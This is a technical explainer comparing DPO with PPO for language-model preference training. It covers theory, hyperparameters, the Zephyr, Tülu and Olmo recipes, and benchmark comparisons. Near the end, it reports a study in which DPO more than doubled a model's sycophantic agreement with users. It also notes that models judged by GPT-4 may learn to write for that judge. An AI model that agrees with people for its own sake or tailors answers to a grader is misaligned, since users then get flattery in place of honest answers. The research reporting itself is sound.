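| PPO detail | Under DPO | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value head, its starting weights, value clipping | Gone | Nothing predicts future reward |
| Advantage estimation and whitening | Gone | All tokens in an answer share one weight |
| Clipped probability ratio | Gone | No earlier policy generated the batch |
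| Reward scaling and centering | Gone | There is no separate score to rescale |
| Sampling during training | Gone | The dataset already contains the answers |
| Adaptive β | Gone | β stays fixed for the whole run |
| KL penalty on each token | Folded into β and the reference model | The loss compares log ratios |
| Reward model | Folded into the policy and the reference model | β times the log ratio acts as the reward |
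| Sampling temperature and length limit | Moved into the choice of data | They shaped the answers in the dataset |
| Fixed score for a missing EOS | Moved into the choice of data | Only the pairs can favor finished answers |
| Padding and masking | Still there | The program has to sum over the right tokens |
| EOS token | Still there | It belongs to the answer's probability |
| Dropout | Still there | It changes the policy's probabilities at random |
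| Learning rate and optimizer | Still there | DPO also trains by gradient descent |

Rafailov and colleagues connect DPO's lack of a value head to the cancelled term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which measures how much reward a prompt offers under the reference model. Without an estimate of something like this term, PPO's updates become noisy, because a high reward may reflect an easy prompt rather than a good answer. A value head provides one estimate. OpenAI's practice of shifting scores so that human-written summaries average zero provides another, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a single-sample estimate. DPO needs no estimate because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

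DPO keeps two of PPO's four models, the policy and the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, a program can compute its log probabilities for the whole dataset once, before training, and then unload it. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half.

The details that became choices about the data are harder to see because someone else may have made those choices. Ideally, the reference model writes both answers and people compare them, but most users take a public dataset whose answers came from other models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the answers as the reference if it is available, and otherwise fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers first. DPO can also learn only from prompts that come with compared answers, whereas PPO can use any prompt once a reward model exists, as OpenAI did with its larger set of Reddit posts.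 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related restriction as DPO's main downside, because methods like PPO accept any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct.

DPO also keeps some of the silent errors. If the program includes padding in an answer's log probability, it adds meaningless terms, and a short answer in a long row gets more of them than a long answer does. Reusing EOS as the padding token is still a mistake, because masking the padding may also remove the real EOS from the log probability sums. Forgetting to mask the prompt becomes harmless if dropout is off, because the same prompt terms appear for both answers and cancel.

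Dropout disturbs DPO's log ratios as it does PPO's probability ratios, and the error accumulates over the answer's tokens. If dropout shifted each token's log probability independently by about 0.1 nats, the log probability of a 100-token answer would be off by about 1 nat.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment task, a GPT-2 model had to continue the opening words of a film review with positive text. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the winner of each pair, so they knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence.

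Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even the versions of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. "Direct Preference Optimization" reports results for PPO from an existing library and for an improved version that normalized the rewards and used better-tuned settings. Getting a respectable PPO baseline for the comparison still required work on these details.

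*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) suggests that DPO won this comparison because PPO's reward model was weak. That can't explain DPO's win over the PPO runs that used the classifier's own scores. DPO and PPO share an objective, and DPO earned more reward at the same KL divergence, so those PPO runs must have fallen short of the best possible reward. The result is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize in this setting, but it doesn't show what a better PPO implementation could have achieved.

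The summarization task used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. All methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, already fine-tuned on summaries. For the first two rows of the table, GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. The other three rows are direct comparisons of DPO with PPO on Reddit posts.

| Comparison | Judge | DPO wins | PPO wins |
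|---|---|---|---|
| Each against Reddit posters' summaries | GPT-4 | 61% | 57% |
| Each against summaries of news articles | GPT-4 | 36% | 26% |
| DPO against PPO | People | 58% | 42% |
| DPO against PPO | GPT-4, asked for a concise summary | 54% | 46% |
| DPO against PPO | GPT-4, asked only for the important points | 47% | 53% |

The last two rows differ only in the wording of the question, yet they have different winners. Rafailov and colleagues used the wording about concise summaries for their main results because it usually came closer to human judgments. Those came from 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, who made 272 judgments and agreed with each other on 65 percent of the DPO comparisons. DPO's lead is therefore small. Its advantage was clearer at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. PPO's summaries fell to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's held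 up much better.

The dialogue experiment used questions and answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the answers people preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those answers. It roughly matched a computationally demanding alternative that samples 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward model score.

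This test had no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model from the developers of the trlX library but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained Pythia model. They used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO. The failure is consistent with the view that PPO was hard for outsiders, but a mismatch in the prompt format could also have caused it.

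Two of the four dialogue samples in the appendix run until they hit the length limit, so DPO had not reliably taught the model to stop. The training data, the limit or the handling of EOS could be responsible. In another sample, GPT-4 rated the dataset's incorrect answer of 11 to "what is 7 plus 2" above a rambling DPO answer that correctly gave 9.

### Why equal optima do not make the methods equivalent

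Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF. This assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both methods use the same β and reference model. The reference model must give every answer a probability above zero, because the log ratio is otherwise undefined. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model gives very little probability. There must also be enough comparisons, across enough different answers, to determine all the reward differences. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, the policy must be able to represent $\pi^*$, and training must find the optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies under these conditions.

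The assumption about the policy is the least realistic. The derivation assumes that the policy can set each answer's probability separately, but a language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first answer's probability therefore lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. At the start, $\theta$ is 0, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

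Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third answers, and people tend to prefer the first. With a β of 2, DPO fits those comparisons by moving $\theta$ to about 0.5, which lowers the probability of the best answer from 0.33 to 0.19 and the average reward to 1.88. Two-stage RLHF, given the same unlimited data, first learns all three rewards correctly, then moves $\theta$ in the other direction, to about −0.3, which raises the average reward to about 2.1. The example is extreme, and a model with billions of parameters has much more freedom, but it shows that the mix of comparisons alone can make the two methods produce different policies, even without noise in the labels.

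Shi and colleagues derive that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$. If the reward model is the limited one instead, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use a reward model. Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with both predictions. The team weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing nearly all of it. These experiments used an online version of DPO, so the difference remained even with fresh samples.

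They also argue that DPO has the harder learning problem. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy has to choose each token according to the reward that later tokens are likely to bring, which depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences. A simple reward function can therefore require a complicated policy. In a two-token task designed to show this, DPO needed many more comparisons than reward modeling to recover the reward equally well. In the GPT-2 experiments, the reward model's lead over DPO's implicit reward grew as the data shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000.

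A policy can lower the DPO loss while still assigning a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the chosen one, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 8 nats, the chosen answer's true reward is 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, the best policy shifts the balance by 0.5/0.1 = 5 nats and still favors the rejected answer by 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases. But 5 nats is the right shift for both methods, since both start from the same formula for $\pi^*$. The problem is real, but it comes from the KL penalty that both methods share.

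With real data, the final distance from the reference model depends on the learning rate and on when training stops, as well as on β. Lambert says that β sets this distance in DPO, which is true at the ideal optimum, where the margin matches how often people prefer one answer to the other. But most datasets record only one verdict for each pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows.

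In practice, PPO and offline DPO differ most in which answers they train on. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios. In the worked pair, the chosen answer's log probability rose by 2 nats and the rejected answer's fell by 3, but the loss would also be 0.47 if they had fallen by 1 and 6 nats. The probability taken from both would then go to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either. Offline DPO doesn't sample these answers, whereas PPO samples them as they become likely and scores them with the reward model.

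## What DPO still needed: Zephyr, Tülu 2 and later models

The DPO paper came out in May 2023. According to Lambert's *Life after DPO* (2024), the first models to use DPO successfully appeared more than four months later. Hugging Face released Zephyr in October, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 2 in November. Lambert says people were working out the right data and settings in the meantime. Lambert co-wrote the papers on both models, so this is a participant's account.

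### Data and settings

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and used no human labels. The team included Huang and von Werra, who described OpenAI's PPO details in the same month. For supervised fine-tuning, they used UltraChat, which contains 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5. A model trained on all of it capitalized words incorrectly and began its answers to simple questions, such as how to clean a car, with "I don't have personal experiences". The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out such replies and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

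The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models. GPT-4 had scored every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They preferred this to always rejecting the worst answer because it gave more variety and made the task harder.

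Training took a few hours on 16 A100 GPUs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, Llama 2 Chat won slightly more often than Zephyr, 92.7 percent of the time compared with 90.6. Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

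Shorter runs separated the effects of the training stages. The SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, and one pass of DPO raised this to 7.00. Continuing to train the SFT model on UltraFeedback's best answers with supervised learning instead lowered its score to 6.19, so good examples alone don't explain the gain. DPO without any supervised fine-tuning reached only 4.76. That model could answer a question but then kept printing the markers that separate conversation turns.

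*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DPO to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model was the largest trained with DPO at the time and scored 7.89 on MT-Bench. In *RLHF progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert recounts that the team copied Zephyr's settings directly and that the first run at 70 billion parameters succeeded, which had never happened before in Lambert's career. The settings worked even though the base model, supervised data and program all differed from Zephyr's, whereas PPO settings had transferred much less well between libraries.

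The learning rate attracted more comment than any other setting. Zephyr's peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and Ai2's model card on Hugging Face gives the same value for Tülu 2. Lambert calls this low enough to confuse many practitioners, whose usual default of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is 600 times higher. In a later post, *Tülu 3*, Lambert describes the breakthrough models as "all contingent on finding a better, lower, learning rate".

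But Rafailov and colleagues had reported a learning rate of one millionth, only twice Zephyr's. Anyone who copied the DPO paper's settings as well as its loss would have started close to the right value. Zephyr added evidence that such a low rate was right for a general chat model.

DPO probably needs small steps partly because its log ratios add up over whole answers, so a small change per token is enough to fit a preference pair. Suppose both answers have 300 tokens and β is 0.1. If training makes each token of the chosen answer about 5 percent more likely and each token of the rejected one 5 percent less likely, each answer's log probability moves by about 15 nats. The margin is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, which implies a preference probability of 0.95.

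The best learning rate also depends on the rest of the setup. *GAW-PO* (2026), which tests a DPO variant that weights tokens individually, uses a learning rate 20 times Zephyr's and larger batches.

| Training run | Learning rate, in millionths | Pairs per batch | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 64 | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries |
| Zephyr, 2023 | 0.5 | 32 | 0.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 64 | 0.05 |
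| *GAW-PO*, 2026 | 10 | 128 | 0.1 |

Choosing the number of passes through the data took some judgment. Zephyr did best with one pass of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of DPO, even though it ranked its training pairs almost perfectly after the first DPO pass, which is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop. After more than one supervised pass, longer DPO training made the model worse. Lambert thought the differences between these runs might be noise. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first pass, 4 in the second and very little in the third. Lambert says the team kept the third pass "for mostly vibes reasons".

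Missing know-how was only part of the reason for the delay. The UltraFeedback and Mistral 7B papers both date from October 2023, so nobody could have trained Zephyr in June. In Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, Lambert credits the two breakthroughs to data and the search for good settings, not to the optimizer. Other teams had less success with DPO. The developers of the chat model Starling saw no significant gain from it in a preliminary trial, perhaps because their starting model had already had another kind of offline preference training. Nvidia tried DPO with a learning rate 18 times Zephyr's and got slightly weaker results than with PPO. Lambert considered neither result conclusive.

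The benchmark scores probably overstate how good both models are. GPT-4 had scored the training answers and also judged MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so the models may have learned to write answers that GPT-4 in particular rates highly. UltraFeedback also contained questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which both models did very well, and Ai2 later released a version of the dataset without them. DPO sharply lowered both models' scores on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test.

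### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

During a DPO run, the implicit reward of the chosen answers often falls, which means the policy is becoming less likely to write them. Interconnects described this as normal in 2023, but someone watching a run for the first time may think it is failing.

Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log probabilities, both answers can lose probability to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, investigated which answers gain it. They call it likelihood displacement when training lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the chosen answers. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

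In the first experiment, the model read a statement and replied with one token to say whether it agreed. After brief supervised training on the preferred tokens, each DPO run used a single prompt and a single pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
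|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could therefore make it say "Yes". Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or conflicting examples, but this experiment used only one example with one-token answers.

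Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the last layer of the network. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$ of its own. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so each token's logit changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

For example, suppose the vectors have only one dimension, with −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". (Real ones have thousands, and these numbers are invented.) The direction of the update is −2 − (−3) = +1, toward "Yes". A step of 0.5 changes the logits by −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 before the step, they are 0.66, 0.05 and 0.29 afterward. "No" is now 14 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8.5 times, so the loss is lower. But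 "No" has become less likely, and "Yes" is almost six times as likely as before. This happens because the subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, so the direction of the update depends only on their difference.

The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for more than 70 percent of the requests. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

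To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the vectors $h$ at all positions in the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. In training runs on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the probability of the chosen answers fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on those with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these changes.

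For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates then rose. Adding a supervised term to the loss, as others had proposed, also prevented the drop but raised the rates less. They think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, since DPO has improved many models. The danger is greatest where small differences in wording separate a good answer from its opposite. Displacement doesn't show up in the loss or in the gap between the two answers, so detecting it requires logging the chosen answers' probability separately and reading samples.

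### Length and the source of the answers

DPO adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, so long answers have more influence on the margin. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 300, and an update lowers the log probability of every token in both by 0.02 nats. The chosen answer's total falls by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 6, so the gap grows by 4 nats even though the update doesn't favor better tokens over worse ones. Razin and colleagues also found that in the pairs with the highest CHES scores, the rejected answer was often the longer one.

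Some later methods average the log probabilities instead. In simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, the quantity inside $\log\sigma$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a gap that the chosen answer has to exceed. SimPO also does without a reference model. In the example, both averages fall by 0.02 and the margin doesn't change. But averaging also changes the meaning of β. For answers of 200 tokens, it makes each term 200 times smaller, so β has to be about 200 times larger to produce the same margin. Someone who switches from a sum to an average and keeps a β of 0.1 will barely train the model.

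Teams using DPO must also choose which model writes the answers. Zephyr's pairs came entirely from other models, so the policy doesn't have to write any of them. Lambert says it helps if the policy writes some, because the loss then works on text the policy is likely to produce, and that his group studied this for Tülu 3. Lowering the probability of an answer the policy would never have written changes little in its behavior. But using the policy's own answers means sampling new ones and having them judged whenever the starting model changes, which brings back some of the work DPO was supposed to save. It also doesn't guarantee success, since the models in the refusal experiment had written all their own pairs.

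### How well the implicit reward ranks new answers

In their 2024 summarization study, Huang and colleagues tested whether DPO's implicit reward ranks answers as well as an ordinary reward model does. They trained DPO models on the same human comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate as their reward models. On validation pairs, the DPO models agreed with the human choice less often than the reward models did, for all three model sizes and all four random seeds.

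They suspect three reasons. First, the reward model's loss applies only to the score at the EOS token, while DPO's loss applies to every token. Second, DPO has the coefficient β, which they set to 0.05 to match their PPO runs. Third, adjusting the reward model's output layer can change a score a great deal, while DPO training has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. The third reason resembles Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy is harder to learn than a reward. The implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected answers generally fell during training.

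The validation pairs were a demanding test because they compared many combinations of summarizing models that were absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues used a single shared learning rate, which simplified the comparison, but it was six times Zephyr's, and they didn't try a lower one for DPO. Their result is good evidence that DPO ranks new answers worse at these settings, but weaker evidence that the problem is inherent to DPO. They also didn't vary the three suspected causes separately.

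### DPO as one stage among several

By late 2024, Ai2 had stopped relying on DPO alone. *Tulu 3* (2024), its next set of models, placed DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that last stage, an automatic check, such as comparing a result with the known answer, supplies the reward. The models had 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same three stages for Ai2's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The table gives benchmark scores for the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage.

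| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |

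DPO improved the model most at chat and programming but made it slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss, although its longer run erased DPO's entire gain in chat. Ai2's main argument for keeping DPO is that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. On this view, DPO prepares the model for reinforcement learning.

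Ai2 also found a cheaper way to make preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either of them is. To test this, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs from two weak models, using the better model's answers as the chosen ones. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose data had required much stronger models. Chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the score on grade-school mathematics by 5.5 points, although that Llama was worse at such problems than the model being trained. For Olmo 3, Ai2 paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Nobody has to judge such pairs, and the two answers usually differ clearly, as Razin and colleagues advise.

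But a model can also learn unintended behavior from pairs with a wide gap. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's DPO data as 125,000 pairs of this kind, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 longer conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user for its own sake) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the large-versus-small pairs alone. As the title indicates, the pairs looked neutral, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

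Other developers also used DPO in 2025. Lambert lists Hugging Face's SmolLM 3, which applied it to reasoning traces to improve results with a simple pipeline. According to *Olmo 3*, SmolLM used no reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related loss for answers individually labeled good or bad, and used a reward model to score the data. Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalized version of DPO on data that included newly sampled answers, followed by reinforcement learning. Nvidia's recipe therefore brings back a reward model and Liquid AI's brings back sampling, both of which DPO had removed, though neither needs a value head for this stage.

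Lambert thinks DPO produces a good, solid model but not the best one. In his view, it suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many different teacher models, but may add less to cleaner ones. Most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models. The Olmo scores support the claim that other methods can achieve better results, since reinforcement learning kept improving mathematics and instruction following well beyond what DPO had reached, and Ai2 stopped the longer run only because it ran out of computing power. The scores also show why a team with fewer resources would still want DPO. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, it accounted for more than two-thirds of the model's improvement by step 750, using a fixed set of pairs and generating no answers during training.

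## Comparisons of DPO with well-tuned PPO

In early 2024, models trained with DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. If DPO had made PPO know-how unnecessary, well-tuned PPO should not have beaten it on the same tasks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on dialogue and programming. That paper and a second comparison that year, by Ivison and colleagues, used models of the Llama 2 generation, so the scores are dated, but the conditions under which each method won are still informative.

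### Dialogue and programming contests

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the latest model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

In the dialogue experiments, Llama 2 7B was trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and its answers were scored by a reward model not used in training. The SFT model averaged 0.53, DPO 0.61, iterative DPO 0.68 and PPO 0.72. GPT-4 compared PPO's answers with DPO's on 100 prompts and preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times. That gap could be due to chance, but human raters also favored PPO, by 45 to 29.

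A second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from the same SFT model, PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5 percent and DPO 55.4 percent. Xu and colleagues raised DPO's rate to 71.8 percent by first fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers, to 80.8 percent by also removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and to 95.8 percent by also removing pairs in which both were safe. The last step made the model much less helpful, and PPO reached its higher rate without any of the three.

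In the programming tasks, automatic tests replaced the reward model. In PPO training on APPS, a collection of contest problems, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The APPS scores in the table are the percentage of introductory problems that a model solved with at least one of five programs. For CodeContests, a harder collection, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that it had tried on the public tests.

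| Model and test | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, APPS | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Code Llama 13B, APPS | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, APPS | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| Code Llama 34B, CodeContests | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

PPO scored 22.4 percent on CodeContests, a record at the time, compared with 16.4 percent for AlphaCode, a larger specialized model. Xu and colleagues write that PPO surpassed the other methods in all cases, but the smallest model did slightly better with supervised training alone.

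Ordinary DPO solved no CodeContests problems, and after one pass through the data it was writing meaningless snippets. This result looks more like a failed run than a limit of DPO. The pairs came from the dataset rather than from the model, and training may have shifted probability from both programs in a pair to nonsense, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. A lower learning rate might have helped, but the paper reports only one learning rate.

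### What three additions to PPO were worth

Xu and colleagues built their PPO program on DeepSpeed-Chat, a public library, so even the basic version clipped the value loss and used generalized advantage estimation. They then added three things in turn. The first was whitening the advantages, which OpenAI's code had done since 2019. Next came larger batches, with 512 answers as the default instead of 64. The third was a reference model that slowly follows the policy:

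$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \tau\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the reference model and the policy, and $\tau$ is a small constant. If $\tau$ is 0.01, each update moves the reference parameters 1 percent of the way toward the policy parameters.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests, any of 1,000 programs |
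|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With whitened advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model on introductory APPS problems, and adding whitening alone recovered nearly all of the loss. The additions made little difference on dialogue, where basic PPO already scored 0.706, higher than both versions of DPO.

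Large batches probably help with programming because correct programs are rare. If 2 percent of a model's programs pass the tests, a batch of 64 has a 27 percent chance of containing no correct program for the policy to learn from. For a batch of 512, the chance is about 1 in 30,000.

The moving reference helps for a different reason. A fixed reference holds the policy near the SFT model, which Xu and colleagues think is too restrictive for hard tasks. Moving the reference also changes the problem PPO is solving, because the penalty then applies more to recent drift than to total distance from the SFT model. DPO's derivation assumes a fixed reference, so PPO with a moving reference no longer shares DPO's objective.

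### Answers outside the preference data

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to answers missing from its data. In their example there are three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The only comparison in the dataset prefers the first to the second. If the policy gives these two answers the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

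$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is 0, even if $a$ is small. A policy that writes the third answer 90 percent of the time and the first 10 percent therefore has zero loss. PPO's objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never writes. They conclude that the solutions to PPO's objective are a proper subset of the policies that minimize the DPO loss.

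DPO's derivation assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability, as real language models do, but the example violates this assumption. Once the third answer is possible, PPO needs a score for it too, and a reward model trained without comparisons that include it may score it too high, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. PPO's remaining protection is that it samples such answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them. The theorem also concerns only which policies have the lowest loss, and training may not end at the bad ones.

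Their experiments suggest that the problem occurs in practice. In a toy task with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. On APPS, they trained Code Llama 13B from two starting points, the pretrained model and an SFT model closer to the preference data. Starting from the pretrained model, DPO's average score was 0.24 percent and PPO's was 13.8 percent. Starting from the SFT model, the averages were 12.8 percent for DPO and 15.1 percent for PPO.

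### The same data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues, who had trained Tülu 2 with DPO in 2023, compared DPO with PPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), using the same preference data and starting models for both. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

The choice of data made a larger difference than the choice between DPO and PPO. Among 14 preference datasets, the best were synthetic and diverse, with separate ratings for several aspects of each answer. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, study co-author Lambert lists the gains for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data raised the average score by 1.3 points. Switching to UltraFeedback added 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added 1.2. A 70-billion-parameter reward model improved scores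 on some benchmarks but not others.

Lambert had heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5%", and the study was partly meant to find out whether open developers were missing something. The study found a smaller gain, which could mean that they were still missing something or that companies measured on different tests. Getting PPO to work took the team several weeks and was "definitely not easy", according to Lambert, and early trials on other base models went less well. The comparison may understate PPO's performance, because the team already had working DPO settings while its PPO program was new.

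### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

The theory by Shi and colleagues favors RLHF when only the policy is too limited and DPO when only the reward model is. When both are too limited, either method can perform better, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. If both are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform them. If only the policy is limited, the fresh samples used in online DPO don't necessarily help, and the theory includes a constructed case in which online DPO stays as far behind RLHF as offline DPO does.

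For the two-token task in which DPO needed more comparisons than a reward model, they also derive how large the difference is. Suppose an answer has $d$ measurable features, people care about only $k$ of them, and there are $n$ comparisons. The squared errors in the learned reward then scale as

$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constant factors. But reaching that error requires searching for the right set of features, which takes too much computation in practice. A faster estimator has a weaker guarantee, which is no better than DPO's with as many comparisons as the proof of DPO's lower bound requires. Ordinary reward models use neither the search nor the faster estimator.

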